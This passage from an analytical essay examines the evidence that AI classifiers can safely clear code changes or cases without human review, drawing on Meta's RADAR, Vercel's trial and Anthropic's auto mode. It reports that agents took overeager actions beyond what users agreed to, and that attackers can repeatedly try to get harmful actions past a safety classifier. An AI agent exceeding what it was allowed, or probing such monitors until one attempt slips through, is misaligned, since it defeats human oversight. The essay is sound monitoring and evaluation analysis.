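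If dangerous changes are rare, the incident rate could stay low even if the language model missed every one it read. Suppose ten of the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed would cause an incident. A model that approved everything would miss all ten, but the incident rate would be only 0.003%. To measure the misses, Meta could send a random sample of the changes that RADAR would land to human reviewers and count the faults they find.

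The published rates are also calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If all the incidents came from the changes it did land, the incident rate for those changes would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety remained stable, but they give one incident rate for the whole period, which could hide an increase after the threshold moved. For example, if a fifth of the changes came after the move and caused incidents three times as often as the earlier ones, the relative rate would have risen from one-seventieth to about one twenty-third, and the average would still be one-fiftieth. Adams and colleagues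 acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

According to a footnote, experts examined every production incident, and the footnote's wording seems to mean that they didn't think a human reviewer would have caught any of them. If they were right, RADAR had no net misses among the incidents. But they already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what a reviewer might have noticed. The footnote also doesn't cover smaller faults that Meta fixed without declaring an incident.

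### How long an audit takes to notice a doubling

Once a classifier is clearing cases, the company should keep sending a fixed share of them, chosen at random, to reviewers. But when harm is rare, this audit takes a very long time to detect a change.

Suppose the imaginary company runs setting A and its reviewers read 1,000 cleared cases each month. Since 40 of the 990,000 cleared cases are harmful, they will find a harmful one about every 25 months. If the misses double to 80, they will find one about every 12 months. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from a single harmful case about whether its misses have doubled.

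The company could decide that misses have doubled if it finds at least 15 harmful cases in a period when it expected about nine. This rule has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. At 1,000 cases a month, reviewers would need nearly 19 years to read enough cleared cases to expect nine harmful ones. To get an answer within a year, they would have to read about 19,000 cleared cases a month, almost twice the number of flagged cases they already read.

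Reading more of the cases just below the threshold, in the proportions described earlier, cuts the 19 years to about 18 months. That works only if the new misses have scores like the old ones. If the 40 additional misses all had very low scores, the audit would find 0.54 harmful cases a month instead of 0.51, and the company wouldn't notice.

Other measures are faster, but each detects only some causes of a rise in misses. The company could give the classifier 50 known harmful cases every month. If the classifier normally misses 10 of them and begins to miss 20, the company will probably notice within a month. It can also track how many flagged cases its reviewers confirm as harmful. The table shows three ways misses could double from 40 to 80.

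| Cause | Harmful cases flagged per month | Miss rate on the known cases |
|---|---|---|
| No change (40 misses) | 160 | 20% |
| The classifier gets worse | 120 | 40% |
| All the existing kinds of harm become twice as common | 320 | 20% |
| A new kind of harm appears, and the classifier never flags it | 160 | 20% |

In the last row, neither of the faster measures changes, so the company can discover the new kind of harm only through its random audit or from someone who notices the damage. This is a good reason to keep the audit even though it is slow. Having a separate model grade a much larger random sample first, as described earlier, can speed it up.

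### Tracing incidents back to the decision

Reports of damage can reveal a change much sooner than the audit can. If people notice one in ten of the harmful cases that the imaginary company's classifier clears, a doubling of those cases would raise the number of noticed incidents from four a month to eight. The company could detect that increase in a little over two months with the same rule.

For each incident, investigators should establish whether the case reached the classifier, what input the classifier received and how it classified the case, and whether the old review would probably have prevented the incident. They can do this only if the company has kept a record of every case, including those that skipped the classifier, and of the classifier version and threshold in use at the time.

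Vercel traced each rollback of its site to the change that caused it, and found that none of those changes had merged automatically. One rollback followed an incident caused by a change that the classifier had correctly labelled high risk but a reviewer had approved. Without the trace, Vercel might have blamed the classifier for the reviewer's mistake.

### When to withdraw the power to clear

The company should decide before launch which results will make it stop using the classifier to clear cases without human review. Once the classifier has saved thousands of hours of review, staff will be tempted to explain away a month of bad results.

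Vercel decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if its engineers turned against the system. The revert limit was too loose for low-risk changes, whose usual revert rate of about 0.39% would have had to rise thirteenfold to reach it.

RADAR sets stricter conditions for some of its automated changes. Each set of instructions for a particular kind of change must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta permanently blocks certain instructions that have caused one. A clean record is stronger evidence when the instructions have produced more changes. If they produced 2,000 changes a day for 60 days without an incident, they probably cause an incident in fewer than one in 40,000 changes. At ten changes a day, the same record would be consistent with one incident in every 200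 changes. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR also requires a minimum number of landed changes, but don't give the number.

The imaginary company could stop clearing a whole category of cases as soon as a cleared case in it causes severe damage. For milder harm, it could act when the classifier misses 16 or more of the 50 known cases in a month. An unchanged classifier would miss that many by chance in about 3% of months, or at least once in nearly one year out of three, so the company should run a second batch of cases before it withdraws the classifier. When there is a new agent model or a new product, the company should suspend clearing until it has repeated the relevant tests.

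Like the original threshold, the conditions should limit both the number and the share of harmful cases, because the number can rise while the share falls. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Anthropic says its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If the merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20%.

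A withdrawal rule is useful only if the company can carry it out. The imaginary company can't quickly find reviewers for another 990,000 cases a month, so it might instead switch to setting B, which sends 50,000 cases to reviewers, and block the most dangerous kinds of action until it has fixed the problem. Auto mode already returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but this wouldn't protect users from a classifier that had started to miss more, because such a classifier would block less.

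### Apollo's retest and misses under attack

When a company repairs a classifier, it has to check that the repair works on new cases and hasn't caused new misses. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode, described earlier, checked both. Anthropic had strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as the state of the code repository.

On the held-out attacks, which Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so its miss rate was

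0.5 × old miss rate + 0.02 × (1 − old miss rate)

If the same proportions held elsewhere, the update would help only where the old miss rate was above about 4%. Where the old version missed 2% of cases, the new one would miss about 3%. Anthropic doesn't report how the update affected misses in ordinary work or how many more false alarms it caused. Once Apollo discloses its held-out attacks, testing the next repair will require new ones.

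After the repair, auto mode missed 7% of all Apollo's attacks. This figure covers only deliberate attacks, so a company needs a separate one for ordinary traffic. Unlike an agent making an honest mistake, an attacker can choose the actions that the classifier is most likely to miss, and can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 52%. The company therefore needs to know how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds and how many ordinary mistakes the classifier misses per month.

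A classifier's miss rate on attacks can't serve as a limit on its miss rate on overeager actions, or vice versa. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's first test, but only 7% of attacks after it was repaired. The two tests used different versions of the classifier, but it is plausible that the overeager actions were harder to catch. Many of them depended on what the user had agreed to, which auto mode often misread, while the attacks were openly malicious.

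Combining the two kinds of miss into one rate can also hide a serious problem. The imaginary company's classifier misses 40 of 200 ordinary harmful cases a month, or 20%. If an attacker then makes 800 attempts and the classifier misses 7% of them, another 56 harmful cases get through. The combined miss rate falls to 9.6%, even though the number of misses rises from 40 to 96.

The two risks also call for different precautions. Vercel never lets changes from first-time contributors merge automatically, however safe they look. It also tests its classifier at each deployment on three scenarios in which someone tries to manipulate it, and requires the classifier to get all three right. This test may reveal that an update has broken something, but a classifier that missed a quarter of such attempts would still pass about 42% of the time.
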